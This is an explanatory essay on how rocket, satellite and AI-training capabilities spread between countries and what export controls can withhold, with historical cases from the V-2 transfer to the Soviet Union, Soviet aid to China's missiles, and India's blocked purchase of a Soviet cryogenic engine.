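# How frontier technologies spread between countries and what export controls can stop: rockets, satellites and AI training

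## What does a country need to build a frontier technology, and what can an export control withhold?

Most technologies diffuse, or spread from the countries that first have them to others, through ordinary trade and imitation, and governments rarely try to stop them. A few need so much money, equipment and practised skill that only a handful of countries have them. When such a technology also has military uses, the governments that have it often try to keep it from rivals. Their main tool is the export control, a law that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad or to foreign persons. The United States and its allies have applied export controls to rockets, satellites and powerful computers for decades. In October 2022 the United States expanded its controls on China to cover the advanced chips used to train AI models and the machines that make such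 chips.

Diffusion here means the spread of the ability to build a technology, and many more countries can use a technology than can build it. Any government with enough money can buy a communications satellite, pay a foreign company to launch it and run a television service through it. If the supplier later refuses to sell a replacement, the government may be unable to build or launch one itself. AI has a similar gap. Anyone with an internet connection can use a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability reached at the time, but few organisations can train one. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, narrow the gap but don't close it, because running or modifying a model takes far fewer resources than training a better one.

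*Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023), a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, quotes J. Fred Bucy, a president of the electronics company Texas Instruments who led a Pentagon task force on technology exports in the 1970s. Bucy saw a product as only the end result of technology, and the technology itself as the know-how to design and manufacture the product. A country that sells finished products may therefore pass on very little technology, while one that sells a factory or trains the buyer's engineers may pass on a great deal. The deliberate passing of equipment, designs or know-how from one organisation or country to another is usually called technology transfer.

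### Rockets, satellites and AI models in outline

A launch vehicle is a rocket that carries a satellite or other payload into space. To stay in a low orbit, the payload has to reach nearly 8 kilometres a second, and no rocket has yet reached that speed from the ground without dropping parts on the way. Engineers therefore stack several stages, each with its own engines and fuel tanks, and each stage drops away after it finishes firing. The first stage lifts the whole stack off the ground. An upper stage fires above most of the atmosphere and supplies the rest of the speed. For high orbits, its engine may have to shut down and restart in weightlessness. Some of the most efficient upper stages burn liquid hydrogen, which at normal pressure stays liquid only below about −253 °C. Engineers call engines that run on such cold propellants cryogenic.

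A ballistic missile is much the same machine as a satellite launcher, but it carries a warhead instead of a satellite and follows a path that comes back down to Earth. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that launch vehicles of all sizes share many technologies and major components with missiles. This overlap is the main reason governments restrict trade in rockets whose stated purpose is peaceful.

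A communications satellite receives radio signals from the ground, amplifies them and sends them back down over a wide area. Many of these satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where one orbit takes as long as one rotation of the Earth, so an antenna on the ground can point at a fixed spot in the sky. A satellite has less in common with a missile than a launch vehicle does. But a satellite needs a launch vehicle to reach orbit, and fitting the two together requires their engineers to exchange technical information.

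A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training means finding good values for the parameters. The computer gives the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with what actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, and developers then train the model further on particular tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes.

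Training a frontier model takes so many calculations that developers spread the work over many thousands of specialised chips. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory beside the processor that keep it supplied with data. The data centre provides electricity, cooling and a fast network between the chips. Code divides the work among the chips and restarts it when some chips fail. Staff choose the training data and the model's design, monitor the training run, and work out what has gone wrong when the model stops improving.

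### The four requirements

A builder of any of these technologies needs explicit knowledge, tacit knowledge, money and specialised inputs.

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down, such as engine drawings, scientific papers and training code. Copying it costs almost nothing. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people learn by doing or by working beside someone, and find hard to pass on in writing. A technician uses it to tell a sound weld in a fuel tank from a doubtful one, and a researcher uses it to recognise early that a training run is going wrong. People disagree about how much the need for tacit knowledge slows imitators. *Why China has not Caught up yet*, a 2018 article on military technology, argues that weapons have become so complex that they are now harder to imitate, even though information travels more easily.

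A country needs money to pay for failures as well as the final product, and it has to expect several failures in a rocket programme. Specialised inputs are the materials, components and machines that a builder cannot easily make for itself, such as guidance instruments for a rocket or AI chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for a data centre.

These requirements interact, so a set of drawings is very useful to a country with experienced aerospace engineers but of little use to one without them. Economists call a country's existing ability to understand and use what it gets from others its "absorptive capacity". This capacity grows with practice, so a country's second rocket or second large model should be easier to build than its first.

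Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that adopting a new way of fighting takes both money and the organisational capacity to change recruitment, training and operations. This adoption-capacity theory predicts that innovations spread to fewer states when they cost more and require more organisational change. Albert Chavez's review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* summarises its main cases. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and reorganisation, and most navies gave up competing, sided with the United States or turned to submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. Nuclear weapons required a lot of money but little reorganisation, and their cost fell over time as information spread and more scientists gained experience.

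The theory is about how armed forces adopt innovations, so it applies only loosely to industries that build rockets or train models. But it does include a useful warning against inferring, just because a country lacks a technology, that an export control kept it away. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons chose to rely on an alliance with the United States instead.

### How a licence works

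The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the military goods, services and technical data on the US Munitions List. These are the stricter rules, and the stated policy is to deny licenses for exports to some countries, including China. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. AI chips fall under the EAR. The choice between the two systems is partly political. The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy* recounts how commercial communications satellites moved from State to Commerce in the 1990s and then back again.

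Under the EAR, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items. Each entry has a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other bodies that it considers a risk. A sale to one of them may need a licence even when the same sale to another buyer in the same country would not.

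*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes how the United States reviews an export license application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nine days to decide it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may each review it, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees, and a cabinet member who loses can appeal to the president. All of this must finish within 90 days, except the president's decision, which has no deadline.

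Reviewers may start with a presumption for or against granting a licence. Under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant must show why they should grant it. Case-by-case review favours neither outcome. *What Does the United States' MTCR Policy Reform Mean* (Bhandari, 2023) reports that the United States moved certain satellite exports from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review after complaints that the old standard led to too many refusals.

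A licence can carry conditions, and officials may visit the buyer before or after shipment to check that they are being met. According to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the branch of BIS that handles licensing had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although controls on Russia and China expanded greatly over that period.

American rules also apply to goods after they leave the country. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines a re-export as the shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. A re-export may also need an American licence. A foreign-made product generally comes under the regulations if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few embargoed states. For some sensitive products, any American content is enough. The foreign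 direct product rules can cover even an item with no American parts, if its maker used specified American technology or a factory that depends on equipment derived from that technology. A US control can therefore apply to a chip that a company in Taiwan makes and sells.

### Which requirements a control can reach

Export controls mostly cannot restrict explicit knowledge once someone has published it. The EAR do not apply to publicly available information, the contents of patents, ordinary university courses or the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. But they can apply to results that a company keeps to itself. A government's power over explicit knowledge therefore depends on how much of it the owners have kept secret.

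Controls on tacit knowledge restrict who may teach or show things to whom. Under the EAR, an American engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California has exported it to that colleague's country. Letting the colleague look at equipment can also count, if it reveals enough about the technology. Lawyers call this a deemed export. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains that the rule exempts permanent residents and people with certain protected status. Fergusson and colleagues found that BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed export applications in 2019, about 4 per cent of all its applications, and that about 44 per cent of the 1,320 concerned Chinese nationals. ITAR similarly controls "defense services", which include training foreign persons to design, make or repair military goods. These rules can prevent teaching, but they cannot remove skills that foreign engineers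 already have.

Export controls can reduce what a rival government's money buys, but not how much money it has. Their best targets are specialised physical inputs, because these have to cross a border and officials can count them. Controls are strongest when the input is a chokepoint, meaning that many need it and few can supply it. If there are other suppliers, the buyer goes to them and the exporting country loses the sale. US regulations call the existence of such suppliers abroad "foreign availability", and an exporter can cite it when appealing against a licence refusal.

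A country that is not the only supplier therefore needs the other suppliers to refuse to sell as well. Allies need legal powers to do this, but CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, says they also need the capacity and the will to enforce their rules. Two international arrangements matter most for what follows.

CoCom was the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc and China from 1949 to 1994. Most NATO members belonged, along with Japan and Australia. It was not based on a treaty, and its members kept its existence secret until 1953. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union.

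The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal 1987 agreement to restrict exports of missiles, large rockets and their parts. Its strictest category covers complete rockets that can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres, along with their stages, engines and guidance systems. Members agree to a strong presumption against exporting these items and a complete ban on exporting the factories that make them, although each government makes its own export decisions. Under the MTCR guidelines, the controls are not intended to impede national space programmes, as long as these could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. That exception is large because the MTCR describes launch vehicle technology as "virtually identical" to ballistic missile technology.

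### Four possible aims

In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling set a demanding test for export controls: they should weaken another country's military by enough to justify the harm to the country that imposes them, including any loss of its own military strength (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2025). To apply this test, we need to know what a control was meant to do, and it could have at least four purposes.

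A government may use export controls to prevent a rival from ever having a technology, which is the apparent purpose of the MTCR's bar on factories. It may want only to delay the rival, which is largely how the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* (2024) interprets US policy on Chinese chips. It may want to raise the rival's costs. The Congressional Research Service points out that a control can in principle do this even where other suppliers exist, because it reduces the total supply. Or the government may want to preserve its own lead. The think tank CNAS (2020) argued that controls on a country as capable as China should protect American technological advantages rather than follow the traditional model of non-proliferation.

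A control can fail at one of these aims and succeed at another. Suppose a country cannot buy a rocket engine and develops its own in twelve years, when with foreign help it would have needed three. The control did not prevent the country from getting the engine, but it delayed it by nine years and probably cost it a good deal of money. Whether the control preserved a lead depends on what the leading country did in the meantime. If its manufacturers lost export sales and cut their research as a result, the gap may be smaller than it would have been without the control. The rival also now has its own engine industry, so a future refusal to sell it engines will achieve much less.

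## How did rocket know-how pass from one country to another?

Soviet engineers began their missile programme by copying the German V-2, which they then improved, and China began its own by copying the improved version. India instead sent engineers to France in the 1970s to work on an engine. Hardware, drawings and people usually moved together, so it is hard to say which mattered most, but comparing the receiving countries gives some idea because they started from very different positions.

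### Germany to the Soviet Union

The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. With an engine that produced about 25 tons of thrust, it carried a one-tonne warhead roughly 240 kilometres. Harrison (2000), in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, cites an estimate that the V-2 programme may have been 1.5 times as heavy a burden on the German economy as the atomic bomb project was on the much larger American one. Countries that developed missiles later did not have to pay for this exploratory work.

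The Soviet Union already had experienced rocket engineers. It led the world in small solid-fuel barrage rockets, and its first liquid-fuel rocket flew in 1933, two years after the first German ones. But its largest liquid-fuel engine had a fifteenth or a twentieth of the V-2's power. Stalin's police had imprisoned some of the best designers, including Sergei Korolev, who worked on rocket aircraft, and Valentin Glushko, who designed engines. The government did not release them until 1944.

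In September of that year Soviet troops overran a V-2 test range in Poland and sent the parts they found to Moscow. In Germany the Americans arrived first. Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2's development, surrendered to them with most of his senior colleagues. US forces shipped out about 100 missiles before handing the area around the main V-2 factory to the Red Army, and they also took 14 tons of documents. According to Harrison, the Soviet search teams found ten complete V-2s. Historians cited in RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet rocket research in Germany after World War II* believe the Americans and British recruited German scientists as much to keep them from the Soviet Union as to learn from them.

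Soviet engineers responded by rebuilding the V-2 programme inside their occupation zone. In the summer of 1945 Boris Chertok, a control specialist, helped found a research institute called Rabe in the town of Bleicherode to restore the flight control system. This was the hardest part of the missile to understand, and most of the key documents for it were missing. Most of the Germans Rabe hired had never worked on the V-2, so Chertok sent agents into the American zone to find people who had. They won over only one senior expert, Helmut Gröttrup, who knew the control system well. He wrote a technical history of the German programme, identified its subcontractors and suggested other people to recruit.

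Other teams redrew the missing plans and translated them into Russian, and Glushko's group resumed engine firings at a test stand that the Americans had left almost untouched. By October 1946 the enlarged organisation, now called the Institute Nordhausen, employed 733 Soviet specialists and between 5,000 and 7,000 Germans. They had assembled at least a dozen V-2s (25, according to one Russian source) and collected parts for about a dozen more. A government decree of May 1946 had required Soviet specialists to work alongside each German and acquire his skills.

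The same decree ordered ministries to prepare to move the work to the Soviet Union. Early on 22 October 1946, police and soldiers arrived without warning at the homes of German specialists and put them and their families on trains. Most of the specialists worked on aircraft. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* puts the number of rocket specialists at 177, while other counts reach about 300, probably because they include people from related fields. The Soviet government paid them well, and Gröttrup's official salary was higher than Korolev's. Their new workplace near Moscow was a half-abandoned artillery plant with no proper storage, and equipment from Germany rusted in the snow.

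In October and November 1947 the combined team launched eleven V-2s from Kapustin Yar, a new test range in southern Russia. The first rockets went far off course, and German guidance specialists helped find the fault. Five of the eleven reached the target, about the same success rate as the Germans had in wartime. A year later Soviet engineers launched twelve R-1s, copies of the V-2 built in Soviet factories with a better tail and guidance system, and seven reached the target. In 1949 they successfully tested the R-2, which could fly about 600 kilometres. Its warhead separated from the rocket, so the rest of it no longer had to survive re-entry.

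### How much did the Germans contribute?

After the 1947 launches, Soviet managers gave the Germans less and less to do. Gröttrup's group had designed a rival to the R-2, called the G-1, which also had a separating warhead. Soviet reviewers praised it in September 1947, but Korolev's deputy pointed out that the R-2 would be easier for Soviet factories to make. The armaments ministry lacked the resources to build both, and Korolev did not want German help. By the start of 1949, the ministry had moved all but two of its 172 Germans to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake northwest of Moscow, where they produced studies and learned almost nothing about what Soviet teams did with them. Nearly all of them had gone home by the end of 1953.

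Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* describes how historians still disagree about what the Germans contributed. Willy Ley, a German-born colleague of von Braun, wrote in 1968 that the Germans had built nothing for the Soviet Union and introduced no innovations. Chertok likewise found no German "birth marks" on the R-7, the large rocket that launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957. But Olaf Przybilski, a historian in Dresden, points out that the R-7's conical shape was much like one Gröttrup's group had proposed. According to the article, the truth is somewhere in between, and the Germans' ideas did speed up Soviet work.

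None of this evidence is very strong. Chertok had his own and his colleagues' reputations to consider, and engineers working on the same aerodynamic problem may arrive at similar shapes independently. But Soviet officials did visit the island to collect proposals, so they had the chance to borrow ideas.

Harrison ranks the knowledge that a large long-range missile was possible as the Soviet Union's most important gain from Germany, followed by the captured hardware, documents and facilities, and then the German specialists. He reasons that the Soviet Union had its own specialists but had never conceived of anything like the V-2. He adds that the Germans' knowledge belonged to them as a team, and that the Soviet authorities wasted much of it by breaking up the team.

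This ranking seems more convincing for the years after 1947 than for 1945 and 1946, when Soviet engineers had incomplete documents for the control system and Germans helped them fill the gaps. We can't tell how long they would have taken with the hardware alone. The American attempt to strip the area had little lasting effect. The Soviet Union had few of the leading Germans, and much of the documentation was gone, but it still had a working copy of the V-2 three years after the war.

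The United States got the better-known Germans and treated them very differently. Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun’s “Rocket Team” and America’s Military-Industrial Complex* describes how von Braun's group recreated its old research centre in America. Von Braun later directed the development of the Saturn V moon rocket, and Kurt Debus, another member of the group, ran the Apollo launches. Harrison thinks German personnel probably mattered more to the United States than to the Soviet Union. The United States had been well behind Germany in rocketry, so it had fewer experienced people of its own to replace them.

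Even so, Sputnik reached orbit several months before von Braun's team launched the first American satellite. The order of the launches doesn't clearly show how much the Germans contributed, because the two countries were building different weapons. Soviet designers made very powerful rockets to carry heavy bombs, and those rockets could also lift satellites. The Americans spent longer making their bombs smaller.

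### The Soviet Union to China

China's rocket programme started with a scientist the United States had expelled. Qian Xuesen had studied at MIT and the California Institute of Technology, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and questioned von Braun in Germany for the US military. In 1950 US officials accused him of being a Communist and took away his security clearance. For five years some officials wanted to deport him while others wanted to keep him because of what he knew. He left for China in 1955.

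*China's space development history* (Erickson, 2014) reports that about a hundred other Western-trained specialists returned around the same time. Qian taught his staff theory and later introduced American methods for scheduling large projects. A former subordinate thought Qian's main contribution was organising the work and persuading Mao Zedong and Premier Zhou Enlai to fund it. In October 1956 the government founded a missile research academy and made Qian its director.

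Soviet help began modestly in September 1956, when Moscow agreed to send two R-1 missiles and five professors and to accept 50 Chinese students. The missiles arrived in December, and the Chinese soon recognised them as simple copies of the V-2, which was by then more than ten years old. In 1957 Mao sent Qian to Moscow with a delegation to ask for something better.

According to the Soviet minutes of the first of these talks, *Protocol No. 1 of the Joint Meeting of the Delegations* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1957), Qian told his hosts that his institute had just over 500 staff, about 400 of whom had left university that year or the year before. It had ordered or designed several wind tunnels but had not yet finished any advanced ones. Its experimental factory was to have about 1,000 workers by the end of 1958, but a Soviet participant doubted that this would be enough.

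The delegation wanted a missile that could carry an atomic warhead 1,000 kilometres, far enough to threaten American bases in Japan. The R-2 could not do this. Wang Yi, of the Chinese general staff, asked the Soviet side to develop such a missile or, failing that, to supply one that was nearly ready, with the equipment and specialists to finish it.

The Soviet officials offered the R-2 and an anti-aircraft missile. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report on Meetings Between Chinese and Soviet Representatives on Rocket Production* (1957), they also recommended that China first set up two research centres, one for rockets and one for guidance instruments. The archive's *Meeting of the Ministry of Defense Industry with Representatives* (1957) records a later session at which Domrachev, a deputy minister, told Qian that there would be no rockets without the two centres.

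Domrachev also quoted rough prices, which show that the missile itself was a small part of the package. One R-2 cost 533,000 rubles without its ground equipment. The full set of technical documents cost 3 million rubles, and the plans for the two institutes and their special equipment came to 17.5 million, before anything was built. These prices reflected Soviet costs, such as the labour of preparing the papers, and are a poor measure of what the knowledge was worth to China.

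The Soviet Union and China signed their agreement on 15 October 1957, according to the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*. Erickson gives the year as 1956, which must be wrong, since the delegates were still negotiating in September 1957. The Wilson Center mentions two R-2 missiles, shipped in January 1958, while Erickson counts 11 R-2s and 100 experts over 1957 and 1958. Both may be right if the two missiles were only the first delivery. The agreement also promised China a sample atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union never sent one and cancelled the agreement in June 1959.

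By then China had begun to manufacture the R-2 with Soviet guidance. The government assigned thousands of engineers, soldiers and new graduates to the work, and by 1961 its fourteen missile factories employed more than 15,000 people. Chinese leaders expected the Soviet experts to leave and ordered technicians at the test base to learn everything they could from them before they did. The last advisers left by 24 August 1960. Seventeen days later China launched a Soviet-made R-2 with Chinese propellant, and on 5 November it launched its own copy.

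In April 1962, American intelligence analysts judged in the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* that China's missile and nuclear programmes had depended heavily on Soviet assistance, but that by mid-1960 both were probably advanced enough to survive without it, as they did.

Designing a new missile was harder than copying one. The first Chinese attempt, the DF-2, failed on its maiden flight in March 1962 because its body vibrated and its engine structure was too weak to withstand the vibration. Erickson explains that Chinese engineers did not yet understand how the parts of a rocket affect one another, which they had not needed to work out to copy the R-2. They studied the failure, built better ground-test facilities and tightened quality control. The DF-2 flew successfully on 29 June 1964, and all eight tests in 1964 and 1965 succeeded. In October 1966 an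 improved version, close to the weapon that the delegation had requested in Moscow nine years earlier, carried a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across China.

To reach orbit, Chinese engineers also had to learn to build rockets with several stages. The DF-4, their first multi-stage missile, failed in November 1969 when its second stage did not ignite properly, but a shorter test flight succeeded in 1970. That year China became the fifth country to launch a satellite, which weighed more than the first satellites of the other four combined. According to an official Chinese history, the country could have done this by the end of 1968 without the Cultural Revolution, when fighting between political factions in the space ministry nearly stopped work on the launcher. If that is right, the Cultural Revolution, rather than the loss of Soviet help, caused more than a year of the delay.

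### France to India

India had a willing commercial supplier in France, but no captured rockets and no superpower patron. France had already licensed a small research rocket to India and helped it set up test facilities for solid-fuel motors. India had much less experience with liquid-fuel engines. One team at the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) had built a fairly primitive engine with about 500 kilograms of thrust, and ISRO had then closed the project.

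The Indian magazine Frontline reports that about 35 ISRO engineers put 100 man-years into developing the French Viking engine, or nearly three years each. They worked alongside their French colleagues during development and could ask them questions, whereas Soviet engineers in Germany had to reconstruct decisions that other people had made years before. ISRO then built the engine in India under the name Vikas, and it powers the second stage of the Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle, the country's most-used launcher.

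This success may have discouraged India from designing its own engines. In the late 1970s, an ISRO committee found that a cluster of four smaller engines burning liquid oxygen and kerosene could replace the Vikas. ISRO's leaders preferred the French design because it was more certain to work. Gopal Raj, a science journalist, argues that the liquid-engine group had acquired an "import culture", which later influenced India's decision to buy a cryogenic engine abroad. Frontline also argues that the kerosene project would have brought India cryogenic technology much earlier. But this judgment is made in hindsight, and the smaller engines might have failed and left India without a launcher.

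### People, hardware or existing skill?

The Soviet Union and China took about the same time to copy a missile. Soviet engineers needed a little over three years from their arrival in Germany to the first R-1 launches, and China needed just under three from the first R-2 shipment to its own copy. They differed much more in the next step, from a copy to a successful design of their own, which took the Soviet Union less than a year and China more than three and a half years.

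China had the better teaching materials, with complete missiles, a full set of drawings and experts whose government had sent them to help, but it lacked a large group of people who had spent years designing rockets. The comparison suggests that a reasonably industrialised country can copy a rocket if it has the hardware and drawings, but that designing a new one depends more on the engineers it already has. However, these are only two cases, and they differ in other ways. Korolev had started to draft the R-2 by mid-1946, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-2 ballistic missile*, so he was designing while others were still copying. China also went through a famine during these years.

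*The Route of V-2 Technology Transfer from Germany to the USSR*, a conference abstract from July 2026, calls imitation a key stage before independent development and describes talent as the crucial resource. This can be reconciled with Harrison's ranking, which puts the German specialists last, because he ranks only what the Soviet Union received and gives much of the credit for the result to its own engineers. He ranks the idea of a long-range missile first, but this applies only to the first transfer. By 1957 every government knew that such missiles worked, and this knowledge alone did not get China any closer to building one.

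Copying first was partly a political choice. Stalin and his officials insisted on starting from the V-2, while many Soviet engineers wanted to move on to their own designs sooner. The officials had a reasonable case, because if a copy of a proven rocket fails, the cause is probably in the materials or the manufacturing, and a new industry can solve those problems before it takes on design. The Soviet advisers left China in August 1960, too late to stop it from making the R-2. But China's engineers then had to solve the design problems of their next missile, the DF-2, without those experienced advisers to consult, which probably explains part of the time they took to get it to work.

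## What happened to countries that were refused rocket technology?

Fourteen countries have put a satellite into orbit on their own rocket, starting with the Soviet Union in October 1957. That is about one new country every five years.

| First orbit | Country | Rocket |
|---|---|---|
| October 1957 | Soviet Union | Sputnik (from the R-7 missile) |
| February 1958 | United States | Juno I |
| November 1965 | France | Diamant A |
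| February 1970 | Japan | Lambda-4S |
| April 1970 | China | Long March 1 |
| October 1971 | United Kingdom | Black Arrow |
| July 1980 | India | SLV-3 |
| September 1988 | Israel | Shavit |
| February 2009 | Iran | Safir |
| February 2012 | Italy | Vega |
| December 2012 | North Korea | Unha-3 |
| January 2013 | South Korea | Naro-1 |
| January 2018 | New Zealand | Electron |
| September 2026 | Germany | Spectrum |

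The list involves some judgement. Italy led the work on Vega, but it was a European Space Agency (ESA) project. The company that makes Electron is partly American, and Naro-1 used a Russian first stage. The list leaves out Russia and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet rockets, and ESA, whose Ariane first flew in 1979. Countries can also lose the ability to build orbital rockets. Britain cancelled its programme before its only successful orbital launch, and Ukraine effectively stopped producing them after it fell out with Russia.

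More than eighty countries have operated a satellite, and most of them bought the launch. Fewer than a dozen can do everything from building satellites to launching them (Draudt-Véjares and Kim, 2025, *South Korea's Industrial Policy for the New Space Economy*).

No new country joined the list of those that had launched a satellite on their own rocket between 1988 and 2009. The MTCR, the 1987 agreement on missile and rocket exports, was in force for that whole period and probably explains some of the gap. But launches also became much easier to buy, so most governments had less reason to build a rocket. Two of the next three countries to join were Iran and North Korea, whose missile programmes the MTCR's members particularly wanted to stop. Both based their launchers on technology from the Soviet Scud missile, which had spread through sellers outside the agreement.

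Germany gives some idea of how long it takes to reach orbit when nobody refuses to help. ESA's *Isar Aerospace achieves first launch to orbit from continental Europe* reports that Isar was eight years old when its Spectrum rocket reached orbit. Its first rocket had flown for 30 seconds in 2025. The company could hire experienced people because German firms had made parts for Ariane for decades, and ESA helped pay for the work.

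### Europe and the Symphonie satellites

In the late 1960s France and West Germany began developing Symphonie, a pair of experimental communications satellites. They planned to launch the satellites on Europa, a rocket whose stages came from different European countries. Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and its sponsors abandoned it after another failure in November 1971. The obvious alternative was an American rocket.

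The United States agreed to launch France and Germany's two Symphonie satellites, but only if the owners used them for experiments and did not sell commercial services in competition with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The United States was Intelsat's largest shareholder. France and Germany accepted, and American Delta rockets launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. European ministers had already approved a new launcher, Ariane, in July 1973. France paid most of the cost. Ariane reached orbit on its first flight, on 24 December 1979.

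The Symphonie conditions were probably only part of the reason Ariane exists, though French officials have often cited them as the whole reason. France had had a small launcher since 1965 and wanted a larger European one anyway. Its partners were less keen, and some German officials would have been content to buy American launches. The conditions gave France a good argument against relying on American launches.

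The United States had refused very little, since it withheld no technology and did launch the satellites. But by the 1990s Ariane was launching about half of the world's commercial communications satellites, many of which would otherwise have flown on American rockets. France also now had large rocket engines that it could license to others, including the Viking, which India built as the Vikas, and the HM-7, a cryogenic engine for Ariane's upper stage.

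### India's cryogenic engine

By about 1982 India's space agency, ISRO, knew it would need a cryogenic engine. Its communications satellites weighed about two tonnes, and the rocket it was developing, the PSLV, could send only about half that weight towards geostationary orbit. Frontline explains that the simplest and cheapest solution was to replace the PSLV's top two stages with a single stage that burned liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen.

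Within a year, a study team produced a 15-volume report recommending an engine with 10 tonnes of thrust and a one-tonne test version to gather data for it. The one-tonne engine received its first funding only in 1986. ISRO tested versions of it in about 1987 and 1988, and one blew up, according to Indian Defense News' *Thwarted, Denied To Tech Dominance* (2026). Around the same time, ISRO's leaders decided to import the technology instead. Judging by other countries' experience, they expected to need about 15 years to develop an engine alone and six with foreign technology.

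India had difficulty finding a seller of cryogenic engines. Japan apparently refused, and talks with the United States failed. France offered the HM-7 for 1,000 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), with restrictions on using it for commercial launches. ISRO was inclined to accept, but the finance ministry thought it cost too much. The Soviet Union, which had first flown a cryogenic engine only in 1987, asked for less than a quarter as much. In January 1991 its commercial space agency, Glavkosmos, signed a contract for 235 crore rupees, or about $128 million. India would get two finished stages, the technology to make its own, and an option to buy three more.

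Two months earlier, the Indian government had approved a rocket with an Indian cryogenic engine, to fly in 1995 or 1996. ISRO now planned to use the Soviet stage instead and later manufacture a copy.

### The American objection

The contract clearly fell within the MTCR's strictest category. One of that category's thresholds is a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of 1.1 million newton-seconds. The Soviet engine had a thrust of 7.5 tonnes, or about 74,000 newtons. The Space Review's *Is ISRO's "cryogenic curse" finally over?* gives a burning time of 720 seconds for the Indian engine that followed its design. With that burning time, the Soviet engine's total impulse would be about 53 million newton-seconds, nearly fifty times the threshold.

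Neither India nor the Soviet Union belonged to the MTCR, but in November 1990 the United States had changed its export law to allow trade sanctions on foreign organisations that broke the MTCR's rules. According to an opinion article in The Week, an Indian magazine, S. Chandrashekhar, an official at ISRO's headquarters, warned that sanctions were inevitable and that the Soviet Union was too weak to resist American pressure. He said no one at ISRO would listen.

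The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and Russia took over the contract. In May 1992 the United States banned trade with both ISRO and Glavkosmos for two years. It also agreed in 1993 to buy $400 million of Russian goods and services for the International Space Station and to let Russia launch nine geostationary satellites by 2000. Russia agreed to follow the MTCR's guidelines. In July 1993 it told India that unforeseen circumstances prevented Glavkosmos from transferring the technology.

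India accepted a revised contract at the same dollar price. Instead of the know-how, it would get two more finished stages and two mock-ups for ground tests. It later bought another three stages at $3 million each. If that was close to the normal price, the extra hardware was poor compensation for the know-how India had lost. The new contract was also in dollars, and with the three additional stages the cost in rupees nearly doubled.

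People disagree about why the United States objected. Liquid hydrogen boils away and is hard to store, so no country has put a cryogenic engine on a ballistic missile. The Space Review's article concludes that the motive was geopolitical and perhaps commercial. According to Frontline, the official reason was that what India learned about joining rocket stages could also be used in long-range missiles. The settlement fits this explanation fairly well, because the United States let the hardware through and blocked only the technology, but it would also fit a wish to delay a future competitor in the launch business.

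The refusal did little to limit India's missiles. India developed its long-range missiles with solid fuel, and in April 2012, before it had a working cryogenic engine, it tested one with a range of about 5,000 kilometres.

### How much of the delay did India cause itself?

In April 1994, ISRO began a formal project to build its own cryogenic stage, with a budget of 280 crore rupees, according to Indian Defense News. Meanwhile, it flew the Russian stages on its new rocket, the GSLV, from April 2001. By Frontline's count, only two of the six flights with Russian stages succeeded. The Russian stage caused two of the failures, and Indian booster rockets caused the other two.

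The first Indian cryogenic stage failed in flight in April 2010. ISRO called off the next attempt, in August 2013, because of a leak in a different stage. The cryogenic stage first worked on 5 January 2014.

If ISRO's six-year estimate was right, the original contract would have given India its own stage by about 1997, 17 years before it actually had one. The refusal caused only part of this delay. ISRO took nearly 20 years from the start of its formal project to its first success. At that pace, a full project begun in 1986, when the small test engine was first funded, would have succeeded in about 2006. By this rough calculation, India's decision to wait for foreign technology caused about eight years of the delay, and the refusal caused about nine.

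The refusal may have delayed India by less or more than nine years. The estimate for working alone was about five years too short, so the estimate for using imported technology was probably too short as well, which would make the delay less than nine years. But Indian engineers had Russian stages to study after 1993, and without them a project that started in 1986 might have gone more slowly. Their first engine followed the Russian design, though they designed a larger one, the CE-20, themselves. In November 2026 ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, told Russian state media that knowledge gained from the purchased stages had helped considerably, according to RT's *Председатель ISRO рассказал о помощи России в области криогенных технологий* (2026). He had diplomatic reasons to be generous, but the first engine's design supports his claim.

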